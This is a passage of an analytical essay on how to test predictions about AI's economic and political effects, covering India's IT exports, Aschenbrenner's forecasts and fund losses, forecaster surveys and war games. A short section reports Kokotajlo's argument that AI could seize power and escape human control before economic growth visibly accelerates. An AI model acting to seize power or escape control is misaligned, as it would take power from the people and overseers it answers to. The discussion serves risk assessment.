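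India's trade figures don't yet show the damage that Citrini imagines. Net income from services rose from $50.9 billion to $53.9 billion in the year to July–September 2026, and computer services were among the exports that grew. The current account deficit increased mainly because India paid more investment income to foreigners. However, the cancellations in Citrini's scenario don't begin until 2027, so these figures are too early to disprove it.

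### Programmers and call centres

India's IT industry seems to have stopped growing fast, though its companies' results are mixed. In the year to March 2026, revenue fell 0.5% at TCS and rose 3.1% at Infosys (Zerodha's Daily Brief, *Indian IT sees some clarity in the unknown*). TCS also had its highest profit margin in four years. In the following quarter, TCS's revenue was 2.7% higher than a year before and it started hiring again after a year of job cuts, but Infosys lowered its growth target (Zerodha's Daily Brief, *Fresh year, no fresh start for India’s largest IT firms*).

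Singh writes in *AI's deflationary impact on India's IT industry* that India's software exports hadn't fallen in 24 years and that AI will take years to have its full effect on prices. A large company's software has to work with old systems, follow regulations and keep running at night, and someone has to take the blame if it fails. Citrini also assumes that AI will cost far less than it does today. Some OpenAI researchers recently used $23,000 worth of AI in a day, more than many Indian programmers earn in a year.

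American data are mixed. Citadel Securities found that job advertisements for software engineers were 11% higher in early 2026 than a year before, and that the share of Americans who used AI at work every day was fairly stable. Haldar contrasts a later Citadel chart, in which advertisements for customer service jobs also rise, with research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson on how many people have such jobs. That research found that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. Both can be true if companies are looking for experienced engineers while employing fewer beginners. Some advertised jobs may also go unfilled.

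Call centres in poorer countries may gain work before they lose it, even though chatbots can already do much of what call centres do. A company that wants to save money can replace some of its American staff with a chatbot and move the rest of the work to Manila. The losses would come later, once AI could also handle the calls that had moved.

The Philippines, which has one of the largest call centre industries, would then be hit harder than India. Its call centres and similar businesses earn about $40 billion a year, so losing 30% of that would cost roughly 2.5% of the country's output.

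### Trade with someone who is better at everything

Comparative advantage, an old idea in economics, is a reason to think exporters would still find something to sell. Countries gain from trade by concentrating on whatever they give up least to produce, even if one country is better at everything.

Suppose that one hour of work, by a person or a machine, produces these amounts:

| | Software | Food | Food given up for one unit of software |
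|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| America before AI | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| America with AI | 400 | 40 | 0.1 |

Before AI, India sells software to America in exchange for food. If one unit of software trades for one unit of food, an Indian worker can trade an hour's software for two units of food, twice what she could grow in that hour. Americans get each unit of software for one unit of food, when making it themselves would have meant giving up two.

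With AI, America is 200 times as productive as India at writing software and 40 times as productive at growing food. Both countries still gain from trade, but its direction reverses, and India now exports food and imports software. If one unit of food trades for five units of software, an Indian can spend an hour growing one unit of food and exchange it for five units of software, instead of writing two in the same hour. Americans get a unit of food for five units of software, when growing it themselves would mean giving up ten.

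But an Indian's hour now provides only one unit of food, half as much as before. If her family needs one and a half units for each hour she works, she can't feed them, even though both countries still gain from trade. Comparative advantage guarantees only that people do at least as well as they would without trade, not that they do as well as they did last year or earn enough to live on. The example also assumes that a programmer can immediately become a farmer and find land.

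Even that guarantee can fail for individuals. If the owners of AI want land and energy for data centres, they may outbid farmers, who could then produce less than before. Once there are enough machines, nobody will pay a person more for a task than a machine would cost. The gains in the example depend on computing power being scarce enough that Americans prefer to use it for software.

Comparative advantage also does not keep the exchange rate where it is. Suppose an Indian programmer earns 900 rupees an hour, or $10 at 90 rupees to the dollar, and AI starts to do the same work for $6. She can compete only if her pay falls to 540 rupees or the rupee falls to 150 to the dollar. If the cost of AI then drops fourfold, the rupee would have to fall to 600 for her to keep her current pay. Most programmers would have found other work long before that. A weaker currency can help an exporter survive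 a somewhat cheaper competitor, but not one whose costs fall by three quarters every year.

### Countries that haven't got rich yet

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), warn that AI could undo much of what poorer countries have gained from world trade over the past half-century. These countries' main advantage has been cheap labour. South Korea and China began with simple exports such as clothing and used the income and experience to move on to cars and electronics. If machines made the simple goods near the customers, countries that hadn't yet begun exporting them would lose that route. New technology may also need fewer raw materials, which would hurt the countries that export them. Most of the profits may go to a few huge companies in rich countries.

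Korinek and Stiglitz also explain why this is harder to put right than unemployment at home. A government can tax the people who gain from AI and support those who lose. But if a whole country loses, the people who gained live abroad, where its government can't tax them. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore want international rules on tax and competition that would share the gains. Canada failed to keep its tax on American technology companies, which suggests how hard it would be for a poorer country to get such rules.

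Raghavendra worries that companies using foreign AI could split each country's economy by becoming so productive that they drive up wages and rents for everyone else. Local businesses would then hold down pay and invest less. His main example is Ireland, where productivity in the sectors dominated by multinationals is about six times as high as in the rest. Ireland is an odd example of the danger, though, because those companies helped it go from one of western Europe's poorer countries to one of its richest. Its government could tax their profits, whereas India would have less to tax if it only bought AI services from abroad.

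Poorer countries would also gain as customers. In the example above, an hour of Indian work buys more software than before, and the same could be true of medical advice or teaching. A clinic with no doctor has more to gain from a good AI than a clinic with ten doctors. Open-weight models make these gains more likely, because a country can run them without paying their developers. Most people in poor countries also do physical work, which may keep its value for longer because robots are still rare.

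Raghavendra wants India to spread AI through the rest of its economy, and mentions a digital assistant from the dairy cooperative Amul that advises farmers on the health and breeding of their animals. Agriculture produces roughly a sixth of India's output, so a 10% increase in farm output would be worth about as much as the loss of 30% of IT exports. It would bring in fewer dollars, because Indians eat most of what their farmers grow, so the country could be as rich as before and still need a weaker rupee to pay for its oil.

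## How can such predictions be tested?

An 18% fall in the rupee in 2027 wouldn't be enough to show that Citrini was right, because expensive oil could cause the same fall. Citrini offered its essay as a scenario, so a fair test would require knowing what Citrini actually claimed, as well as evidence that rival explanations didn't predict, such as a wave of cancelled IT contracts.

### Forecasts, scenarios and stress tests

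A forecast gives the probability of an event by a certain date. A single outcome rarely refutes a forecast, but it can make one forecaster more credible than another. Suppose one person thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, another thinks 10%, and you trust them equally. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the first gave only a 20% chance to what happened and the second gave 90%, so you should now find the second four and a half times as credible. If someone has made many forecasts, you can check whether about 80% of the events she gave an 80% chance happened.

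A scenario only describes what could happen, so it can be useful without being likely. Missed dates are weak evidence against it. A stronger objection is that one of its steps couldn't happen or wouldn't lead to the next. For example, India's large reserves are a reason to doubt the IMF talks in Citrini's scenario.

A stress test assumes a disaster and estimates who would survive it. In 2025 the Federal Reserve tested large banks against 10% unemployment and a one-third fall in house prices. Unemployment stayed below 5%, but that didn't make the test wrong, because it had assumed high unemployment rather than predicted it. Citrini's recession, with 10.2% unemployment, is about as severe, and a bank could use it in the same way. A stress test fails if it leaves out the danger that arrives. The Fed's 2022 test assumed a crisis with interest rates near zero. Rates rose steeply instead, and Silicon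 Valley Bank, which hadn't yet been required to take the test, failed because of them.

Many authors mix these forms. In an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), Aschenbrenner said that he tries to tell "the modal story", meaning the most likely course of events. Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose the date of *AI 2027* the same way. But the most likely of 50 possible stories may still be very unlikely.

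### Why detail misleads

Suppose a story has five steps, and each is 60% likely if the ones before it have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 8%. A sixth step would bring it below 5%. A reader who finds every step more likely than not can easily come to believe the whole story, even though it has about a 92% chance of being wrong somewhere.

Professional forecasters make this mistake too. At a forecasting conference in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group how likely the US and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, though an invasion and a break together can't be more likely than a break alone. The invasion gave a reason for the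 break, which made the break easier to imagine.

The usual reply is that several routes can lead to the same outcome. If ten independent routes each have an 8% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 57%. In practice the routes share steps. If all ten start with the arrival of AGI, which has a 60% chance, and each then needs four more steps of its own, each with a 60% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 45%. It can never exceed 60%, however many routes are added.

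For example, Aschenbrenner expected China to catch up in AI by stealing American models and secrets. According to Dubach, Chinese companies instead learned mostly from published papers and by working out how American models had been made. Someone who rightly doubted the theft prediction in 2024 would still have been wrong to conclude that China would stay far behind.

Supporters of a prediction can also use this reply to dismiss any evidence against it, because they can always suggest another route. They need to name the outcome and a date. It also helps to look for a step that every route shares. If AI stopped improving for several years, for example, nearly all the predicted changes to states, money and trade would come late, whatever the route.

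### How the 2024 predictions have fared

*Situational Awareness* is a good subject for a test because Aschenbrenner put dates and amounts on many of his predictions. The essay's economic figures are mostly in "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", and its political predictions are in "The Project". This is how some of the main ones stood in early December 2026:

| Prediction in June 2024 | What has happened | Verdict |
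|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue passes $200 billion in 2025 | It did, when most analysts had expected $120–130 billion | Right |
| AI outdoes people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026 | The best score on a graduate-level science test rose from 60% to 94% | Right, at least on tests |
| The world invests about $500 billion in AI in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027 | AI infrastructure brought in $337 billion in 2025 | On track |
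| One big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI by about mid-2026 | Anthropic reached an annual rate of $81 billion in October | Late, but not by much |
| Open models fall well behind | The best is about three months behind | Wrong |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | It does much of the work, under supervision | Open |
| A US government project takes charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028 | No such project exists | Open, but unlikely |

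The investment figure comes from S&P Global (2026), which counts suppliers' revenue, a slightly different measure from Aschenbrenner's. His projection implied about $270 billion for 2025, so actual spending was higher. For 2030, however, S&P Global expects $1.2 trillion, far less than the $8 trillion in Aschenbrenner's rough calculation.

Verdicts on revenue predictions can change quickly. In March 2026, Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026) put the best figure for revenue at $60 billion. In June, an anonymous review, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), still considered revenue well behind the prediction, with Anthropic at about $20 billion. Four months later, Anthropic's revenue rate had quadrupled, according to figures from Aschenbrenner's letter reported in 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026).

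Aschenbrenner also expected models to improve by thinking longer before answering. OpenAI released o1, which worked this way, about three months after the essay appeared. Evidence also supports his prediction that electricity would limit American AI more than chips would. Dubach reports that by May 2026 the waiting time for large gas turbines had reached six years, and Meta had ordered ten gas plants for a single data centre project.

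Whether Aschenbrenner's AGI prediction is right depends on a definition that nobody has settled. The *Two-Year Scorecard* will grade it wrong in January 2028 unless AI has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering, but its author was still asking readers what "meaningful" should mean. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research but does none of it on its own, so the prediction has either come true already or is still far from doing so, depending on the standard.

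The political predictions have been the least accurate. In "The Project", Aschenbrenner expected the leading AI companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and democracies to form a coalition. None of this has happened. Dubach describes the plan as the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history, which makes the failure look clearer. But Aschenbrenner wrote that it needn't involve literal nationalisation, and that the companies might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. On that reading, defence contracts with AI companies are a small step in the predicted direction.

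Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon fits neither reading well. The government threatened to force the company to supply Claude, as Aschenbrenner might have expected, and then tried to drive it out of government work. Chip policy is also less clear than Dubach's account suggests. That account covers events up to May 2026 and finds that the US had loosened its controls, but the November rule tightened them again for data centres abroad.

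A play-money prediction market, *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, turns Aschenbrenner's Project into a yes-or-no question. To count, the project must move at least 200 researchers to a secure site, be mainly a national security effort, and spend $1 trillion on computing power. These criteria make the question easy to settle, but they also add conditions that must all be met. A secret project with 150 researchers and a budget of $900 billion would not count, although most people would think Aschenbrenner had been broadly right.

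Dubach explains the pattern by saying that trends in computing, investment and electricity follow regular curves, while political outcomes depend on elections and personalities. This is plausible, since building a data centre takes years and leaves a record of orders, whereas a president can reverse a chip policy in a day. But one author's record is a small sample, and concrete predictions are easier to grade than vague ones.

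The graders also have weaknesses. Claude did most of the analysis for Harris's evaluation and much of the drafting for the *Two-Year Scorecard*, which also relies on Harris's results, so the two are hardly independent. Summaries can also be selective. Prajan (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a *New Yorker* article that lists four of the essay's predictions and says all of them have come true, but the list leaves out the predicted merger of the AI companies and the predicted decline of open models.

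Aschenbrenner's November 2026 letter can be tested more precisely. He predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will together earn more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, about seven times what they earn now. According to 凤凰网, professional investors generally expect Anthropic to reach $120–200 billion. Even $180 billion, which most companies would consider a triumph, would count heavily against his prediction.

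### What the fund's loss shows

Aschenbrenner's fund lost 65% of its value in the third quarter of 2026, including 67% in July. The main cause was borrowing, though people have treated the loss as a verdict on his forecasts. When AI shares fell, banks demanded more cash from the fund, which had to sell many of its shares to the investment firm Citadel, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026).

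An investor with $100 borrows $300 and buys shares worth $400. If the shares fall by 20%, they are worth $320, and she has $20 left after the debt. If they then rise by 25%, she has her $100 back. But if her lenders force her to sell at the bottom, she loses 80% of her money for good. Someone with the same opinion of the shares but no debt could have held them until they recovered and lost nothing.

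Something like this seems to have happened to the fund. According to a second-hand account in 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), the fund held about four dollars of investments for every dollar of its own. About a day after the sale, the shares it had sold rose by 15% to 29%.

The fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September. This is consistent with its other figures, since a gain of 439% in the first half turns $100 into $539, and a 65% loss then leaves about $189. But anyone who invested at the end of June had only $35 left of every $100. Dina reports that the fund has since stopped borrowing.

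The fund's gains and loss are weak evidence about superintelligence. It made money because demand for chips and AI companies rose, which could happen whether or not AGI was near. Bond yields show that Aschenbrenner's proposed bet on real interest rates above 10% has not paid off. Musk, who agreed with him about superintelligence and robots, commented that the timing of an investment matters enormously when the curve is so volatile. Investors who borrow to bet on a correct forecast can still be ruined by price swings along the way.

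### What panels of forecasters expect

Asking many people for probabilities avoids relying on one author's story. These surveys and panels cover AGI and what might follow it:

| Who | When | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| 738 AI researchers | 2022 | Once machines match people at every task, a 10% chance that they become vastly better within two years, and 60% within 30 years |
| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | An even chance by 2047 that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people |
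| More than 300 experts on AI, economics and policy | 2025 | A 23% chance that progress by 2030 looks most like the "rapid" scenario they were given |
| About 2,000 people on Metaculus | February 2026 | A 25% chance of AGI by 2029, and 50% by 2033 |

The 2022 survey result is the most directly relevant to the period between AGI and superintelligence. The typical researcher thought this period would probably last more than two years. But the respondents answered before ChatGPT came out, and far fewer people have studied how long the period will last than when AGI will arrive.

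The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the expertise of the people answering it. The 2023 survey also asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, which should mean nearly the same as every task. The answer was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 date for every task. The *Two-Year Scorecard* reports the 2047 date as 2040. It also says expert opinion moved from about 2060 to 2033 in six years, but 2033 matches the date from Metaculus, whose members are mostly not AI researchers. Among researchers, the date moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

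Panels have also underestimated the pace of technical progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to expect some technical milestones earlier than panels predict.

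This is only a weak reason to expect explosive growth, because the economy hasn't surprised forecasters in the same way. In a later study by the same institute, economists still typically expected American growth below 10%, even when they had to assume rapid progress in AI. Either they have overlooked what AI researchers see coming, or they know more about how slowly economies change. Growth above 10% in a country that had adopted AI widely would show that the economists were wrong.

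Probabilities for wars, coups and currency crises are scarcer. Forecasters could produce more of them by asking conditional questions. A panel might put the chance of a major attack on an American or Chinese data centre at 2% over two ordinary years and 10% over the two years after AGI. The difference would show how strongly the panel believed that AGI leads to conflict, which a single overall figure would hide. Only one of the two forecasts could be scored, though, and AGI would need a clear definition first.

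### What role-playing exercises can show

In a role-playing game, people have to make decisions themselves instead of predicting what others will do, as they would in a survey. Intelligence Rising had been run 43 times in four years by 2024, and about 25 exercises were held during the preparation of the *AI 2027* scenario. Players who represent rival governments often find moves that a single author would miss, and they learn which facts they lack when they have to decide.

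War games have sometimes given good warnings. In 1964 American officials played one, called Sigma II, in which bombing North Vietnam failed to break its will to fight. The US began a long bombing campaign the next year, with much the same result.

But the organisers of these games usually decide what follows from each move. When the American team in Paris blocked chip exports to China, the choice revealed something about the players. The game's design then raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan, so the increase isn't evidence about what China would do. Repeating the game 43 times with the same assumptions wouldn't make it evidence.

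Repeating a game is more useful if the organisers randomly vary one detail between groups. Between 2018 and 2020, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider and her colleagues ran a nuclear crisis game with more than 100 groups. Some groups had a secret way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and most of those groups used it. Researchers could test deterrence by sabotage similarly by telling half the groups that a rival would reach superintelligence in three months and the other half that it would take three years. If both halves attacked equally often, the length of the period would matter less than most forecasters think.

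Even then, players know that nobody will die. They might attack more readily than real leaders would, or act more cautiously because colleagues are watching. RAND's exercises with policy experts are probably more realistic than games with students, but neither can measure how likely a war is. RAND's computer simulations have a similar limit, since their results depend on the ranges of values their author chose.

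### Signs that might come in time

Kokotajlo has long argued that faster economic growth, which many economists would take as the clearest sign of a transformation, may come too late to warn anyone. AI would have to spread through millions of businesses to raise world output, but it might only need to overcome its opponents to seize power. People could therefore lose control before GDP growth sped up. New technologies may even slow growth at first, while companies pay to reorganise.

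Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers dominated the world's oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but world output didn't start to grow much faster until the nineteenth century. This shows that power can shift long before growth speeds up. The comparison is loose, as Kokotajlo accepts, because the conquests took two centuries and the conquerors were people.

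The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagrees. He expects AI products to reach customers so quickly that output will accelerate before any loss of control. Whether economic change comes first probably depends on the prediction. A coup or an attack on a data centre could come before any change in GDP, but a collapse in exports or tax revenue is itself an economic change and would appear in official figures.

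Those figures would still be slow. The US publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after each quarter ends and revises it later. In a period of five months, officials would see one or two new estimates, and the first would mostly describe the time before AGI. These measures could give earlier or more specific warnings:

| Prediction | What to watch | Latest reading | A possible alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
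| AI rapidly improves itself | Speed of capability gains, measured by outsiders | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic | Five times the earlier pace and still rising |
| AI companies keep their best AI to themselves | Share of computing power they use internally | About 15% at Anthropic, for its own use of Claude | More than half |
| One country pulls away | Lag of the best open-weight models | About three months | More than 18 months |
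| Rivals prepare to attack | Secrecy around models and laboratories | China still lets companies publish model weights | Both governments move research to military sites |
| Governments need their people less | Share of tax revenue from work | Somewhat less than half in the OECD | A steady fall, along with cuts to schools and health care |
| Exporters lose their customers | New and renewed IT contracts | India's computer services exports are still growing | A year of falling contracts without a recession among clients |

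The alarm levels are rough judgements, and other people might choose different ones. Setting the levels before the readings arrive matters more than their exact values. The 18-month lag comes from the *Two-Year Scorecard*, which would reopen its verdict on open models if the lag stayed that long for two generations.

Figures from inside AI companies would change first, but they are easy to misread. At OpenAI, agents now do about eight workdays for every human workday, up more than elevenfold from 0.7 in May 2025, according to Aschenbrenner's letter in 腾讯科技's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026). METR found that progress at Anthropic had only about doubled, and attributed roughly 80% of the increase to help from AI. The companies differ, but the contrast suggests that much agent work adds little to progress. Outside tests of what new models can do come closer to measuring results than hours worked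 or lines of code, which measure effort.

A useful set of indicators should also be able to give reassuring results, and forecasters who would raise their probabilities after a bad reading should be willing to lower them after a good one. For example, if agents worked ten times as many hours in 2028 as in 2026 while capabilities improved no faster, the case for an intelligence explosion would be much weaker.

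### Who gains from the predictions?

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that talk of superintelligence serves the people who build AI. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes his description of superintelligence as "a quasi-political forecast" with little basis in scientific consensus. He argues that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it and leave the decision to a small group of technologists.

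A forecast that treats governments' choices as fixed may discourage them from trying alternatives, such as banning certain research, slowing it down or sharing control of it. In "The Project", Aschenbrenner says that his main claim is descriptive, but he also calls a government project the only sane option. A reader who accepts the first claim has little room left to dispute the second.

O'Sullivan's argument about the science is weaker. Researchers don't agree on a date, but thousands of them, many at universities, have estimated a substantial chance of AGI within a few decades. People outside the companies can also check many of the claims, as METR has begun to do.

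Aschenbrenner's fund bought shares in Anthropic in early 2025, and the investment has since grown almost fifteenfold, according to 凤凰网. If more investors believe his forecasts, he can become richer before any of them comes true. Dubach points out that financial analysts normally have to disclose such interests, but essayists don't. Even a warning can benefit a company, since Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a waiting period for its own models.

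Forecasters can also act against their financial interests. Aschenbrenner says he gave up close to $1 million in OpenAI shares because he wouldn't sign an agreement limiting what he could say about the company. Sceptics such as PIMCO, which manages bonds, have financial interests too. These interests are a good reason to check the figures more carefully, but they don't show that the figures are wrong.

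Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that economists model AI as transforming production while property rights, markets and governments carry on as before. In the usual formula for interest rates, for example, growth can jump to 30%, but the government still repays its bonds and courts still enforce contracts.

His view has some historical support. Before the First World War, more than a million French savers bought Russian bonds. They could have predicted Russian growth and interest rates perfectly and still lost their money, because the Bolsheviks refused to pay the debt in 1918. Models that hold institutions fixed are least reliable for the upheavals that the boldest forecasters predict.

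Economists can reasonably answer Kulveit that they have to hold something fixed, because if property, money and the state could all change at once, almost any result would be possible and no evidence could count against the theory. A better response is to state which institutions a model depends on and then remove them one at a time. For instance, a forecast that the owners of AI will grow rich could come with a second estimate for a world in which voters tax most of their gains, and a third for one in which nobody enforces their property rights.

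### The resemblance to science fiction

A prediction's resemblance to science fiction is weak evidence for or against it. Writers have imagined so many futures that nearly any forecast about AI resembles one of them, so a false forecast is almost as likely to sound like a novel as a true one. Critics still often dismiss these predictions because they sound like science fiction, and enthusiasts sometimes take the resemblance as a sign that novelists saw the future coming.

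It does give a reason to be careful with details. Novelists need villains, secrets and sudden reversals, and a forecaster who grew up on their books may find those events easier to imagine than a slow dispute over electricity permits, even though being dull doesn't make the dispute less likely.

H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in *The World Set Free* in 1914, three decades before anyone built one. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the following year. But Wells's bombs exploded for weeks, and an airman dropped them from an aeroplane by hand. A critic in 1914 could have shown that much of the story was absurd and still have been wrong to dismiss the possibility of atomic bombs.
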